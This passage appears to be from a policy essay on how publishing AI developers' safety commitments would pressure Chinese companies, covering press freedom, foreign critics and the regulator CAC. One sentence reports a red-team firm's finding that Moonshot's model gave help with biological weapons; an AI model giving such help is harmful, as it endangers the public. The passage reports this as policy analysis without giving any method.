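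Publication would put less pressure on a Chinese developer, because the people who might use the document against it have less freedom. A Chinese newspaper would take a risk by accusing a national champion of endangering the public, and employees have little protection if they speak out. Foreign critics can supply some of the missing pressure when a company has customers abroad. Mindgard says Moonshot responded to its findings on biological weapons only after the BBC asked for comment. A company that sells mainly to Chinese state enterprises would have less to fear from foreign news coverage.

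Publishing would still be useful, since researchers anywhere could compare a company's promises with tests of its open-weight models. But in China most of the pressure would have to come from officials. Unlike a newspaper, the CAC could delay a launch after receiving a confidential report, but only if it were willing to reject a politically acceptable model for giving too much help with a weapon.
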